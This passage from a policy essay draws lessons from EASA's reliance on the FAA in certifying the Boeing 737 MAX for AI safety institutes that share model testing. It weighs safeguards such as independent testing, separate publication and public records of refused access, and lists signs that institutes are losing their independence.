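Aviation regulators have relied on each other's work for decades. The regulator in the manufacturer's country does most of the certification, and regulators elsewhere approve the aircraft after a narrower review. Boeing's home regulator is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose European counterpart is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

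A safety agreement between the EU and the United States took effect in May 2011. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that because of the agreement, EASA had become less and less involved in FAA-approved projects, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). The National reports that EASA had largely entrusted the certification of American aircraft models to the FAA.

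Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA in June 2012 for approval of the 737 MAX. EASA most closely examined the new features it had been told about, such as the engines and the cockpit displays. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, "was not adequately highlighted" to the agency as either new or critical. Both regulators approved the aircraft in March 2017.

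MCAS relied on a single sensor. When that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly forced the nose down, and two aircraft crashed. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

EASA still followed the FAA after the first crash, endorsing its emergency instructions the day they came out. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, other regulators did not wait for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and EASA on 12 March. The FAA, which had originally certified it, grounded it on 13 March, the same day as Canada. A rule requiring all of them to agree would have kept the aircraft flying in China and Europe for longer.

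#### What EASA's own review added

EASA then spent more than 20 months examining the aircraft. According to Aviation Today (2021), Ky said that the agency had "started from scratch", going back to the original safety assessment and to the assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. It found problems well beyond MCAS:

- Damage to one bundle of wires could have moved the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch without any command from the pilots. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could fly again.
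- In a simulator, the procedure for unreliable speed readings overloaded the crew. Boeing rewrote it, and pilots may now switch off a false stall warning.
- Boeing had not suitably tested whether sensor faults would spoil certain high-precision flight paths. EASA ran its own simulator tests, was not satisfied, and banned the aircraft from flying them.
- When EASA's pilots flew some failures in the simulator, the results differed from those in Boeing's documents.

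This list comes from EASA, which was judging its own work after an embarrassing failure. Its report also shows that EASA had chosen wiring rules as one of the subjects for its first review, and the unsafe wiring still got through. More independence gives a second regulator the chance to find a fault, but the regulator may still miss it.

EASA also relied partly on other regulators' tests for one type of failure, because the pandemic limited its pilots' time in Boeing's simulator. FAA (2020) describes a joint evaluation of pilot training by the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators, using airline pilots from all four places. The regulators then made their own decisions. EASA (2021) issued its own conditions for the aircraft's return and did not adopt the FAA's, which had come out two months earlier.

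In another joint review with room for dissent, the FAA invited nine foreign regulators and NASA to examine how it had certified the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls. Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains that members could submit recommendations whether or not the others agreed. They found that the FAA had followed its rules for modified aircraft, but that those rules did not adequately consider the combined effect of many small changes. Institutes should note that the FAA, which set up the review, excluded the aircraft's return to service from its scope.

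#### What changed afterwards

Ky promised that EASA would assess the safety of American aircraft itself, and The National reports that the change also covered Canadian and Brazilian aircraft. He warned that closer scrutiny would delay certification, according to Travel Weekly. The change also caused friction. AIN's *Dickson* (2021) reports that the FAA's head, Steve Dickson, assured two senior members of Congress in a letter that the FAA took Ky's remarks seriously and was working to keep the two regulators' methods consistent.

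The United States also changed its own system. A December 2020 law made the FAA revise its certification policies, including how it delegates work to manufacturers (Congressional Research Service, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). Another provision will eventually ground any 737 MAX that lacks a better system for measuring the angle of the airflow and a way to shut off certain alerts. FAA (2025) sets out the enforcement plan. EASA had agreed a similar sensor improvement with Boeing in 2021, though it is unclear how far that influenced Congress.

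EASA's *Large Aeroplanes Safety Emphasis Items list* (2025) sets out subjects that need particular attention when the agency reviews American projects under a revised version of the agreement. EASA did not go back to checking everything. Selective review seems a sensible compromise for institutes as well. C could accept most of A's results and still examine a few subjects itself, choosing them without asking A which ones matter.

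#### Where the comparison fails

EASA has legal powers that AISI lacks. Boeing cannot sell an aircraft to European airlines without EASA's approval, so it had to cooperate when EASA asked for more tests. Halden, by contrast, can refuse B's request for a second look and launch anyway. The European Commission is in a better position, but probably only once a model is on the market.

In this case, EASA lacked information about MCAS, and it does not accuse anyone in its report of pressing it to hide a finding. The case is therefore good evidence about relying on a lead institute, but it provides little evidence about threats or self-censorship. No one can know whether EASA would have understood the danger of MCAS in 2017 if it had looked.

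EASA also took 20 months to review a grounded aircraft, while institutes may have a few days with a model that is about to launch. An air crash is impossible to overlook, but if institutes soften a finding about a model, there may never be an event that sends investigators back to the report.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Institutes can agree on common minimum terms and sign separate contracts. Halden then has no single contract to cancel, and B can compare any offer with those terms instead of relying on Halden's account of what A signed. However, separate contracts weaken the institutes' bargaining power where they do similar work. The common terms could also become the most that Halden offers anyone. Institutes should describe them as a minimum and show each other their signed terms.

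**A right to test alone** would let any member run its own tests without the lead's approval. Suppose C tests outside the channel, so that the 10% chance of shared pressure affects only A and B. If C still softens its report 20% of the time, the chance that all three soften their reports falls from 10.7% to 2.7%. However, Halden would have to support another team in a busy month, and C would need enough staff to use the right. A less demanding version would reserve two days for tests that members choose themselves.

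Separate publication makes it harder to remove a finding from every report. Institutes could still publish a joint summary, with each free to add its own conclusions, much as the foreign regulators did for the FAA. But the reports may conflict, Halden will quote the mildest, and readers will find three reports harder to use than one. Publishing the test settings would help readers compare them.

**A rotating lead** prevents Halden from building influence with one office over years, and it lets other institutes see how the lead chooses tests. But A leads because it has the most skilled staff. If C takes over for a launch, the tests may be worse, and Halden's engineers will have to explain everything again. Rotating by subject, with B leading on biology and A on cyberattacks, would reduce both problems. The institutes should fix the rota in advance, or Halden could time a launch for the weakest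 lead.

The group could also adopt a clause requiring all members to respond if one is excluded. The strict version, in which everyone stops testing, protects members only if it deters exclusion. Suppose each of three institutes has an independent 10% chance of being excluded for a given year. Without the clause, they lose an average of 0.3 institute-years of access. With the clause and the same chance of exclusion, there is a 27% chance that at least one is excluded and all three stop testing, which raises the average loss to 0.81. The clause reduces lost access only if it cuts each institute's chance of exclusion from 10% to below about 3.4%, which is a lot to expect.

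The strict clause also lets a hostile government stop all the testing by excluding just one institute. A milder response would be safer. All members could ask Halden for a written reason within five days and publish its answer, or report that it gave none, while testing continues. This would deter exclusion less, but the other institutes could keep testing if one lost access.

**Public records of refused access requests** would help outsiders see a pattern. Each entry could give the date of the request, the answer, any reason offered and whether the developer or a government decided. An institute that publishes these records loses some goodwill and might reveal a model that the developer has not announced. Waiting until a month after the model's launch to publish the entry would avoid revealing it early. Institutes would also have to refuse confidentiality terms that cover the negotiations,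 and write "unknown" where they do not know who decided.

If the institutes can win only two of these terms, they should probably choose the rights to test alone and to publish separately. With both, one stubborn institute can find a problem and report it even when the shared channel fails. It needs both because the right to publish is of little use to an institute that sees only someone else's summary.

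### Signs that independence is being lost

Outsiders cannot watch the negotiations, but they can compare what institutes do with what they publish. The share of completed tests that end in a public report is a useful figure. Some results are dangerous to release, so a low share is not suspicious in itself, but a sudden fall should prompt questions, particularly if it affects every member at once.

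The figure would help in CAISI's case. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* says the center's agreements aim to share information, encourage voluntary improvements and inform the government. It does not list informing the public as an aim. CAISI's later silence may reflect those aims or pressure from above, and its published count of evaluations does not show which.

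The content of reports can also suggest that independence is weakening. Institutes that test separately should sometimes disagree, so identical wording and a long run without dissent would be odd. It would be more worrying if the institutes reported few serious flaws before release while private testers kept finding them afterwards. A fall in reported flaws may mean that models have improved, which an institute can check by buying ordinary access after launch and repeating some of its tests. If an institute has stopped doing even this, lack of access is unlikely to be the reason.

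Other signs appear in the way a group works:

- Members stop proposing tests that the lead has not suggested, or the lead rejects the same kind of test every time.
- The gap between a model's release and the reports on it lengthens for all the institutes together, without a security flaw that needs time to repair.
- Reports no longer mention test limits, missing model versions or requests that the developer refused.
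- A member leaves the group or loses access, and neither it nor the others give a reason.

None of these signs proves that anyone has applied pressure. A staff shortage could cause most of them, and a new secrecy law could cause the rest. They are easier to interpret if the institutes publish basic figures before any dispute begins, including how many tests they ran, how many reports they released and how long the developer's review took.
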